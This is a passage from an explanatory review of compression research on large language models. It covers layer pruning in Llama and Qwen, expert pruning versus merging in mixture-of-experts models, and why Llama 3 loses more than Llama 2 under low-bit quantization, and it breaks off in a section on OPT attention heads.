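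Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and the vector (10, 0) enters a block. If the block adds (0, 1), the vector (10, 1) leaves it. The angle between the two vectors is 5.7 degrees, so d is 0.03 and the block is a good candidate for deletion. If the block adds (0, 10) instead, the angle is 45 degrees and d is 0.25. If it adds (10, 0), d is zero even though the vector's length doubles. Ignoring length makes some sense because the next layer normalises its input and so receives almost the same numbers either way.

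After deleting the block, Gromov and colleagues "heal" the model by fine-tuning it briefly on web text. They increased the number of deleted layers until accuracy on MMLU fell to the 25% expected from guessing:

| Model | Share of layers removed when accuracy falls to chance |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B to 70B) | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft, 2.7B) | 25% |
| Qwen, first generation | 20% |

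Accuracy stays nearly flat up to that point, then drops suddenly. The main result, that half the layers can be removed, applies to Llama 2. Mistral 7B has a similar design, but its accuracy collapses after far fewer layers are removed.

Within Llama 2, the 13B and 70B models tolerate more layer removal than the 7B model. Gromov and colleagues suggest that small models have less redundancy because they were trained on more text relative to their size, or that deep models have more layers to spare. Llama 2 70B has more layers than the 7B model and was trained on a tenth as many tokens per parameter, so comparing the two models cannot separate these explanations.

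The choice of block does not matter much if the model is healed by fine-tuning afterwards. The researchers also tried deleting the deepest layers, except the very last, without measuring angles. This did far more damage than the angle method before fine-tuning, but the two methods performed nearly equally well afterwards.

### ShortGPT and the growing residual stream

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented a similar method at about the same time. It scores each layer separately as one minus the average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, then deletes the layers with the lowest scores. The deleted layers need not be adjacent, and the main experiments involve no retraining. The table gives the models' scores before and after removing about a quarter of the parameters. In XSum, the model writes a one-sentence summary of a news article. Baichuan 2 is a Chinese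 model family from the company where several of the researchers work.

| Model | MMLU | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.0 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

The paper's introduction gives 52.2 rather than 54.7 for the pruned Llama 2 13B on MMLU. The shortened Llama 2 7B still picks the right option about as often as before, but it can no longer write a summary. In a quantized copy of the same model, deleting nine of the 32 layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8 while MMLU stayed at 43%. Jin and colleagues had earlier found the opposite when they deleted individual weights. Perplexity hardly changed, but the model became worse at recalling facts.

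A small angle is also weaker evidence of a useless layer than it seems. Men and colleagues point out that in models that normalise the input of each layer, as Llama does, the residual stream grows longer with depth while each layer's contribution stays about the same size. For example, if every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, the stream has length 2 after four layers and length 8 after 64, so the fifth layer turns it by 27 degrees and the 65th by 7. This calculation applies to a model with random weights, so deep layers look redundant before the model has learned anything. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) likewise attributes the redundancy to the architecture rather than a fault in training.

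The last layer is an exception to the pattern. Removing it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity on a sample of books from 7.6 to 13.4. Removing only its attention heads had almost no effect, so nearly all the increase came from removing its feed-forward network, which Men and colleagues regard as part of the mechanism that picks the next token.

They also deleted layers from Mamba and RWKV, two language models that are not transformers, and concluded that redundancy in depth is universal. With a quarter of the layers removed, Mamba 2.8B kept 90% of its average score and RWKV 7B kept 73%. But Mamba scored only 26% on MMLU before any layers were removed, barely above guessing, so its score there had little room to fall. The RWKV figure is more informative, and it is worse than any of the four transformers' results.

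### Do the deep layers store little?

Gromov and colleagues offered two explanations for their result. Either training fails to make good use of the deep layers, or the shallow layers hold most of the knowledge and the deep ones do something else. They favoured the second after testing Llama 2 70B on other tasks. As soon as they removed any layers, accuracy began to fall on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short text. But accuracy on MMLU stayed flat whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. They concluded that deep layers matter for reasoning, and that writing a long answer does not in itself depend on them.

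HellaSwag doesn't fit that explanation well. Its score depends on the probabilities a model assigns to whole endings, so a model whose next-token probabilities have become less accurate will score lower even if its reasoning is no worse.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tried hard to repair the damage. They removed a quarter of the layers from newer models and fine-tuned them on answers that the unpruned model had written, which worked far better than ordinary training data. Llama 3.1 8B regained about 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that require writing, including maths and code. They then gave pruned models the most favourable treatment they could afford, training all the weights on solutions to GSM8K's own practice problems:

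| Model | Original GSM8K score | After pruning | Best score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

More training might close the gap. Shrestha and colleagues looked at a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had received much more. Nvidia had removed half its layers and then trained it on about 94 billion tokens. It scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the unpruned baseline's score. This is weak evidence either way, because the model had lost twice as many layers and had not been through its final stages of training.

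Men and colleagues had guessed that removing layers hurts performance on writing tasks because small errors accumulate over a long answer. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues deleted one layer at a time and asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", checking only the first token of the answer. Accuracy still fell sharply when they deleted certain layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. Errors cannot accumulate over a single token, so the model had lost some of its ability to do arithmetic. In Qwen 2.5 7B, deleting layer 23 produced many more unbalanced parentheses in code. The location of the sensitive layers varied by model.

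### What Llama and Qwen do with their depth

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied the effect of skipping layers without trying to compress the model. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K problems, skipped one layer, and recorded how much the output of each later layer changed. In a second version, they skipped the layer only at earlier token positions and measured the effect only at later ones.

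Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the prediction at the current position about as much as skipping one in the first half, but it had little effect on what later layers computed and almost none on later positions. The second half therefore seems to adjust the probabilities for the next token without producing much that the model reuses. Csordás and colleagues checked this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. From about the middle of the model onwards, these early predictions quickly came to resemble the final one.

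This finding explains much of the pattern in the pruning results. By the middle layers, a model may already rank the right letter first, which is enough for a multiple-choice test, while perplexity worsens with the loss of every layer that refines the probabilities. The finding explains the arithmetic failures less well, since some came from removing layers near the middle, where the model is still combining information. A block chosen for its small angle can include some of those layers.

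Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that models use more layers for harder problems. They averaged the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's effect on later positions, and the average didn't rise across five difficulty levels of competition maths or with the number of facts a question chained together. They also trained linear maps from the layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of the much deeper 14B model. Each layer best predicted the layer at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more steps. The samples were small, with 10 problems in most experiments and 20 per difficulty level, and the comparison of two depths used a single pair of models.

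Extra depth still helps. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* reports that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors. If so, deleting one layer should raise loss slightly, which matches the steady rise that Gromov and colleagues saw after healing.

Llama is the clearest case of a model with a lightly used second half, and several generations of Qwen differ from it. In the first generation, Gromov and colleagues found unusual groups of similar layers near the bottom of the network. Shrestha and colleagues deleted some early layers from Qwen 2.5 7B with little effect. In experiments by Csordás and colleagues, Qwen3 8B and 14B behave much like Llama, but Qwen3 32B doesn't. Its early layers hardly build on one another, and it starts combining information across positions only at around layer 40. Deleting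 the deepest layers first worked on Llama 2, but it would be risky on Qwen3 32B.

### Pruning and merging experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router scores all the experts for each token and picks the top few, often eight of 128. The layer's output is the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by a number called a gate that the router computes:

y(x) = Σ g_k(x) · f_k(x)

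Every expert must be held in memory even though each token uses only a few, so removing experts can save a lot of memory. Developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly, but *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) notes that use remains very uneven in practice, which makes pruning possible.

Expert pruning deletes some experts, and the router then selects from the rest. Expert merging replaces a group of experts with one whose weights are an average of theirs. Merging seems less destructive because it keeps something from every expert, and earlier papers had found that it did better than pruning on multiple-choice tests.

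Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) argue in *REAP the Experts* that merging experts causes an error that no choice of average can remove. Suppose expert A always outputs 10 and expert B always outputs 2. If the router gives them gates of 0.4 and 0.1 for one token, their combined contribution is 4.2. If it gives them 0.1 and 0.4 for another, their contribution is 1.8. The usual merging methods add the two gates, which makes 0.5 for both tokens, so a merged expert that outputs the average of 6 contributes 3 in both cases. The router can no longer adjust the balance between the two experts for each token. The error grows with the variation in the gate ratio and the difference between the experts. Pruning also causes error, because tokens that would have used a deleted expert get a substitute, but the router still controls each surviving expert separately.

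The next problem is which experts to delete. Trying every combination is hopeless, as *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) points out for models with 128 experts per layer: there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to keep half of them. REAP, the method Lasby and colleagues propose, gives expert j the score

S_j = (1/|X_j|) · Σ g_j(x) · ‖f_j(x)‖

where the sum runs over X_j, the sample tokens that the router sent to that expert. It deletes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer. Like Wanda's score for a single weight, this one measures the size of a contribution and not just the size of a parameter.

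REAP divides each expert's total contribution by the number of tokens it receives, which protects specialists that receive few tokens but contribute a lot to each. If one expert contributes 0.1 to each of 1,000 tokens and another contributes 2 to each of 10 tokens, their totals are 100 and 20. A rule based on totals or token counts would delete the second expert, but REAP scores them 0.1 and 2 and deletes the first.

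### REAP's results

Lasby and colleagues tested seven models, including Llama 4 Scout, ranging in size from the 21-billion-parameter ERNIE 4.5 to Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. They did no retraining. The table shows average scores, in per cent, for two of the models. HC-SMoE is a merging method.

| Model | Method | Experts removed | Code | Maths | Creative writing | Multiple choice |
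|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Original | – | 55.8 | 88.7 | 81.1 | 72.1 |
| | REAP | 25% | 55.1 | 88.8 | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| | REAP | 50% | 54.1 | 85.7 | 71.8 | 50.3 |
| | HC-SMoE | 50% | 36.4 | 72.8 | 0.8 | 54.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Original | – | 58.0 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| | REAP | 25% | 58.5 | 87.9 | 83.1 | 67.4 |
| | REAP | 50% | 51.5 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 55.4 |
| | HC-SMoE | 50% | 41.9 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 56.4 |

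Merging experts matches or beats REAP on multiple-choice tests but does much worse on other tests, so a study that used only multiple-choice tests would have wrongly favoured merging.

The two largest models lost even less on code. SWE-bench asks a model to fix real faults in software projects.

| Model | Experts removed with REAP | Code | SWE-bench | Tool use | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
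| Qwen3-Coder-480B | None | 63.6 | 54.0 | 69.0 | 75.0 |
| | 25% | 62.4 | 54.0 | 69.8 | 74.8 |
| | 50% | 61.9 | 52.2 | 67.4 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K2 | None | 63.1 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 78.0 |
| | 25% | 64.0 | 58.0 | 63.5 | 77.3 |
| | 50% | 62.4 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 64.3 |

Deleting the half of the experts that received the fewest tokens reduced Qwen3-Coder's code score to 1.0, so the rule for choosing which experts to delete matters greatly at this size. Kimi K2's score on multi-turn tool-use tasks fell from 35.5 to 16.4, a larger loss than in its average for tool use.

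Five of the six authors list an affiliation with Cerebras, which makes AI chips. A chip vendor gains if large models fit on less hardware, so independent tests are worth looking for. Cerebras released the code and some of the pruned models, so others could run them.

The choice of sample text also inflates the results. Lasby and colleagues used code to choose experts when they tested code generation, and maths problems when they tested maths. When they used general web text instead, code generation collapsed, and several compressed models scored zero. The good scores therefore show only that half the experts are dispensable for one kind of work.

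### Independent tests in 2026

Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, compared REAP with a newer merging method, REAM, on tasks from the web-hosting company Hostinger, where the two researchers work. They compressed Qwen3-30B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and ran each version on 2,000 examples of five tasks, such as finding a brand name in a description or writing an HTML marketing email. REAP did significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons and REAM in two.

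With a quarter fewer experts, Qwen3-30B kept 93.6% of its average score on the two writing tasks under REAP and 62.5% under REAM, although the two methods were within a point of each other on academic benchmarks. With half the experts, it kept 70.3% under REAP. Most of the loss on emails came from broken formatting, such as invalid data structures, bad mobile layouts or text that never stopped.

The comparison also tests Lasby and colleagues' explanation. REAM doesn't add gates together, so it avoids the flaw they identified, and it keeps almost the same experts as REAP. The remaining difference is that REAM averages the unwanted experts into the ones it keeps, so the averaging itself seems to be harmful. But Rasymas and Kvedaras compressed each model only once per setting and used their own adaptation of REAM's code.

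The same researchers, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), found a serious failure in REAP in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. They pruned four models using either English or Lithuanian sample text and gave them the same 900 reading-comprehension questions in both languages. When they used English text to choose a quarter of the experts to remove, the median loss was 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. One version of Qwen3-30B still scored 93.3% in English but fell from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, which is no better than guessing.

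Lithuanian sample text prevented most of this loss and did not significantly harm English comprehension. REAP kept 90–94% of the same experts with either language. The few that differed mattered a lot because Lithuanian text relies on a handful of experts near the end of the network, where eight experts receive 55–72% of its selections, compared with 19–39% for English text. Other studies that Rasymas and Kvedaras review found that English samples worked well for widely spoken languages, at least at moderate pruning, so the problem may mainly affect languages with little training text.

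The results also depended on the model family. With English Wikipedia as the sample text, removing a quarter of the experts lowered Gemma 4's English score by 19.7 points, while the other three models lost almost nothing in English. With half its experts removed, Gemma 4 scored no better than chance in Lithuanian with any sample text, and in English with four of the six. The "near-lossless at 50%" finding therefore applies to code in particular models, much as the finding that half the layers can be removed applies to multiple-choice questions in Llama 2.

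### Lessons for mixture-of-experts models

As with dense models, multiple-choice tests can mislead after experts are deleted, but the error can go in the other direction. Deleting layers from Llama spares multiple-choice accuracy and damages maths, while deleting experts had the opposite effect in Lasby and colleagues' tests. However, Rasymas and Kvedaras cite a 2026 study by Ali and colleagues in which multiple-choice accuracy held up while GSM8K and code scores collapsed. Which ability survives seems to depend heavily on the sample text, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

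Sample text has much less influence on layer removal than on expert removal. Gromov and colleagues deleted Llama 2's deepest layers without using any sample text and, after healing, got nearly the same result as when they used text to choose the layers. Every token passes through every layer of a dense model, so almost any text gives some idea of what a layer does. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, the router may send no tokens from an English sample to an expert that the model needs for Lithuanian. REAP then gives that expert a score of zero and deletes it first.

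Removing layers reduces both memory use and computation per token, while removing experts mainly saves memory because the model still uses the same number of experts for each token. For example, removing half the experts from Qwen3-30B cuts the memory it needs at 16 bits from 61 gigabytes to about 32.

Dense and mixture-of-experts models both depend heavily on a few of their parts. Zeroing four activations ruined Llama 2 7B, and a 2026 study by Su and colleagues, cited by Rasymas and Kvedaras, found that removing three of Qwen3-30B's 6,144 experts can break it. The two cases are only partly alike, because a researcher can restore the activations by setting them to fixed numbers, while an expert's output changes with every token.

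Pruning also beat merging in dense models, on average. Men and colleagues compared ShortGPT with LaCo, a method that merges similar layers. On Llama 2 7B, LaCo kept 80% of the original model's average score and ShortGPT kept 86%. On the 13B model, they kept 86% and 92%. But the merged 7B model scored 15.6 on XSum, while ShortGPT's version fell to 0.7, so merging was better for writing in that case, the reverse of what Lasby and colleagues found for experts. M-SMoE, a method that merges experts, did much better on code in models with a few large experts, such as Llama 4 Scout with 16 per layer, than in models with many small ones. Lasby and colleagues expect this because a router with few experts to combine varies its gates less. To predict how a closed mixture-of-experts model would respond to compression, an outsider would need to know at least how many experts it has and how it routes tokens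 among them.

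## Why Llama 3 loses more than Llama 2 at low precision

Llama 3 loses more performance than Llama 2 when researchers delete some of its weights or round its weights to four or three bits. In November 2024 two groups attributed such losses to how much text a model was trained on relative to its size. A year later a third group argued that the learning rate matters more. The third group could test this because some developers publish intermediate checkpoints, which Meta does not do for Llama.

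### Llama 3 at four, three and two bits

*An Empirical Study of LLaMA3 Quantization* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways of quantizing Llama 3. The simplest, round-to-nearest, splits the weights into groups of 128 and rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of values spaced evenly between the group's smallest and largest weights. If a group runs from −0.3 to 0.3, neighbouring values lie 0.04 apart at four bits, 0.086 at three and 0.2 at two. GPTQ also rounds the weights, but as it goes it adjusts those it has not yet rounded, to offset the errors so far, much as SparseGPT does after deleting a weight.

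The table gives perplexity on WikiText with the weights rounded and the activations left in 16 bits.

| Model | Method | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Round-to-nearest | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 4,200 |
| Llama 3 8B | Round-to-nearest | 6.1 | 8.5 | 27.9 | 1,900 |
| Llama 3 70B | Round-to-nearest | 2.9 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 460,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | GPTQ | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 60.5 |
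| Llama 3 8B | GPTQ | 6.1 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 210 |
| Llama 3 70B | GPTQ | 2.9 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 11.9 |

At three bits, round-to-nearest raises perplexity by 22% in Llama 2 7B and more than quadruples it in Llama 3 8B. With GPTQ, perplexity rises by 15% in Llama 2 7B and 34% in Llama 3 8B. At two bits, both models are useless with either method, so it is hard to tell from those results which is more fragile. At eight bits, Llama 3 8B's perplexity barely changes.

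Llama 3 is still the better model after rounding. A four-bit version of the 8B model scores 62.5% on MMLU, while Llama 2 7B scores 45.5% at 16 bits.

A common method for recovering accuracy lost to quantization also failed on Llama 3. The method adds a small set of extra weights to the quantized model and trains only those. Training them on Alpaca, a small set of instructions, raised four-bit Llama 1 7B from 35.1% to 38.4% on MMLU, above the original model's 34.6%, but lowered four-bit Llama 3 8B from 62.5% to 56.7%. Huang and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 had already learned so much that a tiny dataset could not make up for the damage.

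### The data explanation

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 1,875 tokens per parameter, compared with 286 for Llama 2 7B. If a model stores more information in each weight, the same rounding error should destroy more of it.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, looked for a formula. They trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens each, rounded the weights with GPTQ, and measured δ, the rise in loss. This formula fitted well:

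δ = C · (D^0.51 / N^0.34) · e^(−P/0.59)

- D is the number of training tokens. Doubling it raises the damage by 42%.
- N is the number of parameters. Doubling it lowers the damage by 21%.
- P is the number of bits per weight after rounding. Removing one bit multiplies the damage by about 5.4.
- C is a constant that sets the overall scale.

The exponents of D and N are fairly close, so the damage depends roughly on tokens per parameter. The formula also implies that, past some point, more training makes the quantized model worse. Kumar and colleagues saw this in their smallest model at low precision.

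C and the last term cancel when Llama 3 8B is compared with Llama 2 7B at the same number of bits. Llama 3 was trained on 7.5 times as much text, which multiplies the predicted increase in loss by 7.5^0.51, or about 2.8. Its slightly larger size divides that by 1.05, so the formula predicts that Llama 3's loss will rise about 2.65 times as much as Llama 2's.

The measured rise in loss is the logarithm of the perplexity ratio. With GPTQ at three bits, it is ln(8.2/6.1) = 0.30 for Llama 3 and ln(6.3/5.5) = 0.14 for Llama 2, so Llama 3's loss rises 2.2 times as much. This is close to the prediction, considering that the formula comes from models with at most 220 million parameters. With round-to-nearest, Llama 3's loss rises 7.7 times as much, far more than predicted, although Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of curve for that method in their own models.

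The formula is less accurate for Llama 3 70B, which it predicts will lose about half as much as the 8B model. With GPTQ at three bits, the 70B model does lose about half as much on newspaper text, but it loses about the same on web text and twice as much on WikiText. Huang and colleagues also used WikiText as the sample text for GPTQ, so it is probably not the fairest test.

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from Pythia models in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*. They took 20 checkpoints from each of six model sizes, between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, and rounded the weights to four, three and two bits. In their formula, the damage from rounding grows with the number of training tokens (as D^0.53) and falls with the number of parameters (as N^0.23). This predicts 2.8 times as much damage for Llama 3 as for Llama 2.

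Their formula also predicts the absolute rise in loss, and for Llama 3 its prediction is much too high. For a 7B model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it predicts a rise of about 0.4 at four bits. The GPTQ results for Llama 3 8B correspond to rises of only 0.06 on WikiText and 0.12 on web text, or 0.14 and 0.25 with cruder rounding that doesn't treat each group of 128 weights separately. Ouyang and colleagues could fit a formula of the same form to Llama and Qwen, so the form seems to carry over better than the constants. The overestimate for Llama 3 makes their best-known forecast, that models trained on 100 trillion tokens will quantize badly, look too pessimistic at four bits.

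### The learning-rate explanation

Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually over the whole run. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end, in a phase called the cooldown.

Kumar and colleagues used a cosine learning rate schedule, so doubling the amount of text also doubles the number of steps the model spends at low learning rates. Similarly, later Pythia checkpoints have seen more text and also have lower learning rates. Neither experiment can show whether the extra text or the learning rate caused the greater loss at low precision.

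*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) used GPTQ to round the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects to three and four bits. The models had up to 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. For each checkpoint, the study measured the percentage by which rounding raised the loss.

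The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3B model from Hugging Face, whose learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens. Its quantization error rose early in training, stayed roughly flat, then jumped when the learning rate began to fall. By then SmolLM3 had seen about 3,300 tokens per parameter, far more than Llama 3 8B saw in all of its training. If the amount of training text alone caused the error, it should have kept rising while the learning rate was constant.

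The Allen Institute trained the OLMo 2 models, from 1B to 32B parameters, on 4 to 6 trillion tokens with a cosine learning-rate schedule, then lowered the rate steeply over a short second phase. Quantization error grew slowly in the first phase and sharply in the second. This is weaker evidence that the decay raises the error, because the institute also switched to higher-quality text for the second phase.

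The error grew as the learning rate fell even in two unusual models, Amber and Apertus. In Amber, a 7B model, the error rose sharply after a brief spike in the loss, although the unrounded model recovered. In Apertus, an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the error was large and erratic from the start, possibly because of numerical problems.

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained their own. They trained a 160M-parameter model at a constant learning rate up to 100 billion tokens and added cooldowns at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion. The quantization error was about the same after each cooldown, whereas it would have almost tripled between 12 and 100 billion tokens under the formula from Kumar and colleagues.

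They then repeated the earlier experiment with both schedules at 70M and 160M parameters. With the cosine schedule, the error grew with the amount of text, as Kumar and colleagues had found. With warmup-stable-decay, it grew more slowly at 70M and did not grow at 160M.

Kumar and colleagues had already checked whether their result depended on the learning-rate schedule by replacing the cosine decay with a linear one in their 30M-parameter model. The damage still increased with the amount of training text. But a linear decay also lasts longer in longer runs, so that check doesn't answer the objection.

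Higher peak learning rates also gave smaller errors in the 160M model. A peak of 0.003 gave a better quantized model than 0.001 even when the two models were about equally good before rounding. The same pattern appeared in an OLMo 2 7B run of 300 billion tokens. Stronger weight decay helped too, as in Cohere's earlier experiments, but less than a higher learning rate did.

### Flat and sharp minima

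One possible reason is the shape of the loss around the final weights. If rounding changes the weights by a small vector Δ, the loss of a well-trained model rises by approximately

½ Δᵀ H Δ

where H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. With a single weight this is half the curvature times the squared change. A change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 if the curvature is 2 and by 0.1 if it is 20.

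Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the 160M model's overall loss curvature stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose quickly during the cooldown. Rounding moved the weights of models trained with lower peak learning rates a shorter distance, but it hurt their performance more because the loss curved more sharply around those weights.

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that late Pythia checkpoints differ from one another only in the third or fourth decimal place, and took this as a sign that well-trained models rely on fine precision. But a low learning rate makes these changes small whether or not the models rely on fine precision.

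Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to lower the curvature directly. At each step their method moves the weights a little in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. They trained an existing OLMo 2 1B checkpoint this way for another 50 billion tokens. Four-bit quantization then reduced its benchmark performance by 40% less than it did for a copy that had continued with the usual recipe. A similar method in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) helped much less, cutting the rise in a Pythia-70M model's perplexity from 11.1% to about 10.4%. The choice of optimiser made more difference.

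Results from Pythia-160M complicate this explanation. In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) rounded the weights of all 154 Pythia-160M checkpoints without GPTQ-style correction. The table shows the change in perplexity at some of these checkpoints.

| Training step | Learning rate, share of peak | Perplexity before rounding | Rise at 4 bits | Rise at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 40.1 | 7% | 0.04% |
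| 70,000 | 57% | 33.7 | 11% | 0.11% |
| 83,000 | 44% | 34.4 | 19% | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 34.0 | 47% | 0.20% |
| 143,000 | 10% | 35.3 | 517% | 0.79% |

The four-bit damage began to rise sharply at around step 80,000, soon after the unrounded model had stopped improving. Armstrong attributes the damage to the updates that continued after the improvement stopped, since the learning rate was still nearly half its peak. But the learning rate had already been falling for a long time, and the model had also seen about 1,000 tokens per parameter, so this result is consistent with both explanations. Armstrong did rule out the possibility that a few extreme weights had stretched the rounding grid, because such weights became less prominent as the damage grew.

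Armstrong also restarted training from step 70,000 and raised the learning rate back to its peak every 10,000 steps. After 30,000 steps, this model lost 16.7% at four bits, compared with 12.3% for one on the original schedule, so raising the learning rate again late in training may not help. But the restarted runs are a poor guide to normal training, because they used batches of about 8,000 tokens instead of two million and their perplexity before rounding worsened to 44.

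### Averaging weights instead of lowering the learning rate

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints smooths out the random movements caused by a high learning rate, which is also part of what a cooldown does. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160M model at a constant rate and averaged its last five checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart. The averaged model was worse than a model trained with a cooldown before quantization, but at three bits it beat every cooldown model they had trained.

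Released models made by averaging weights also did well. The larger OLMo 2 models are averages of the models from several final training runs, and they lost less at three bits than any of those models. The released SmolLM3 is a weighted average of a late version (90%) and an earlier one (10%), and it lost less than either.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, published in October, worked out why one way of averaging can win at four bits and lose at two. They describe each saved copy as a point on a smooth path of progress plus random noise. Averaging reduces the noise but pulls the model back towards older weights. If copy d, counted back from the newest, gets the share w_d, then

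lag = Σ d · w_d  and  remaining noise = Σ w_d²

If ten copies spaced 500 steps apart have equal shares in the average, the lag is 4.5 copies, or 2,250 steps, and 10% of the noise variance remains. If the shares decrease linearly from newest to oldest, the lag drops to 1,500 steps, but 12.7% of the variance remains.

They trained OPT-style models from scratch to test this. In the 125M model, the straight-line average was better at four bits and the equal average at two. With coarse rounding, it seems worth giving up some recent progress to reduce noise. In the 1.3B model, their averages beat two learning-rate decay schedules on mean perplexity across four, three and two bits, with both GPTQ and a second method. The gain was largest at two bits, where perplexity is usually highest, so that setting probably dominates the mean.

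### What remains of the data explanation

Kumar and colleagues found a real pattern, which their critics reproduced. With a cosine schedule, a model trained on more text loses more when quantized. A high number of training tokens per parameter is therefore still a useful warning sign for a released model trained with an ordinary schedule.

Training on more data is much less convincing as a cause. A different learning-rate schedule removed the growth in quantization error in a 160M model, and SmolLM3 passed 3,000 tokens per parameter with little change in error. Some effect remains, since the error still grew slowly in the 70M model and rose slightly in the 160M one while the learning rate was constant. The data explanation would also predict the strongest effect in the smallest model.

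The biggest gap in the evidence is scale. In the 160M experiment, the cooldown did about the same damage after 12 billion tokens as after 100 billion, but even 100 billion is only 625 tokens per parameter. SmolLM3 was trained on far more tokens per parameter but had only one cooldown, so nobody knows whether an earlier one would have done less damage. In a model like Llama 3 8B, the cooldown could still do more damage because the model has seen so much text.

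Llama's published weights can't show whether the error at low precision grew slowly during training or jumped late. Meta released only the final weights, so each model gives one measurement, taken after the learning rate had fallen. Watts and colleagues describe Llama 3's recipe as a cosine schedule, so its longer training probably also included more steps at low learning rates. Meta also changed the tokenizer and the training text. Testing the 70B models adds more final measurements but doesn't show how the error changed during training.

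The data explanation would gain support if a Llama 3 checkpoint from before the learning rate fell already lost much more than Llama 2 at three bits. SmolLM3 and OLMo 2 came with such checkpoints. They can't show what happened in Llama 3, but they show that quantization error doesn't have to keep rising with the amount of training text.

### Closed models

For most closed models, outsiders don't know the number of training tokens or the learning-rate schedule, and usually don't know how many bits the company uses to serve the model. If the company rounds only the weights, and to eight bits, the results for Llama 3 8B and Pythia-160M suggest little is lost. At four bits, the loss could be small or large, depending on choices the company has not published.

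A company that plans to serve a model at four bits can also prepare for it by keeping the learning rate higher, averaging checkpoints, or training with low-precision weights, as OpenAI did in the later stages of gpt-oss. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained at lower precision lost less when rounded further. A forecast based on Llama 3, whose weights Meta trained in bf16, could therefore be badly wrong for a closed model of the same size trained on the same amount of text.

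Users who notice that a closed model has become worse can't easily tell whether quantization is the cause, since other parts of the product may have changed too. The company can find out by running the 16-bit and served versions on the same questions.

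## Attention heads and neurons in OPT

Pruning is also useful for interpretability, because the damage from deleting a part shows how much the model relied on it. In 2022, researchers at Amazon and the University of California, Los Angeles deleted attention heads and feed-forward blocks from OPT-66B to find out which ones the model needs to do a task from a prompt. A year later, a group at Meta recorded which neurons in OPT models ever activate. Both groups found that large parts of OPT-66B do very little.

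### The heads and blocks that OPT-66B needs

Language models can often do a new task after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "France → Paris, Italy → Rome, Japan →", for example, a model may continue with "Tokyo". In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) asked how much of OPT-66B this ability requires. The model has 64 layers, each with 72 attention heads and one feed-forward block. Together, its 4,608 heads hold 21.7 billion parameters and its 64 blocks hold 43.4 billion. The researchers used 14 tests of question answering, common sense and language understanding, with zero, one or five solved examples.

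To score a feed-forward block, they removed it, ran a test again and recorded the drop in accuracy. Doing this for every head would have taken too many runs, so they estimated each head's importance instead:

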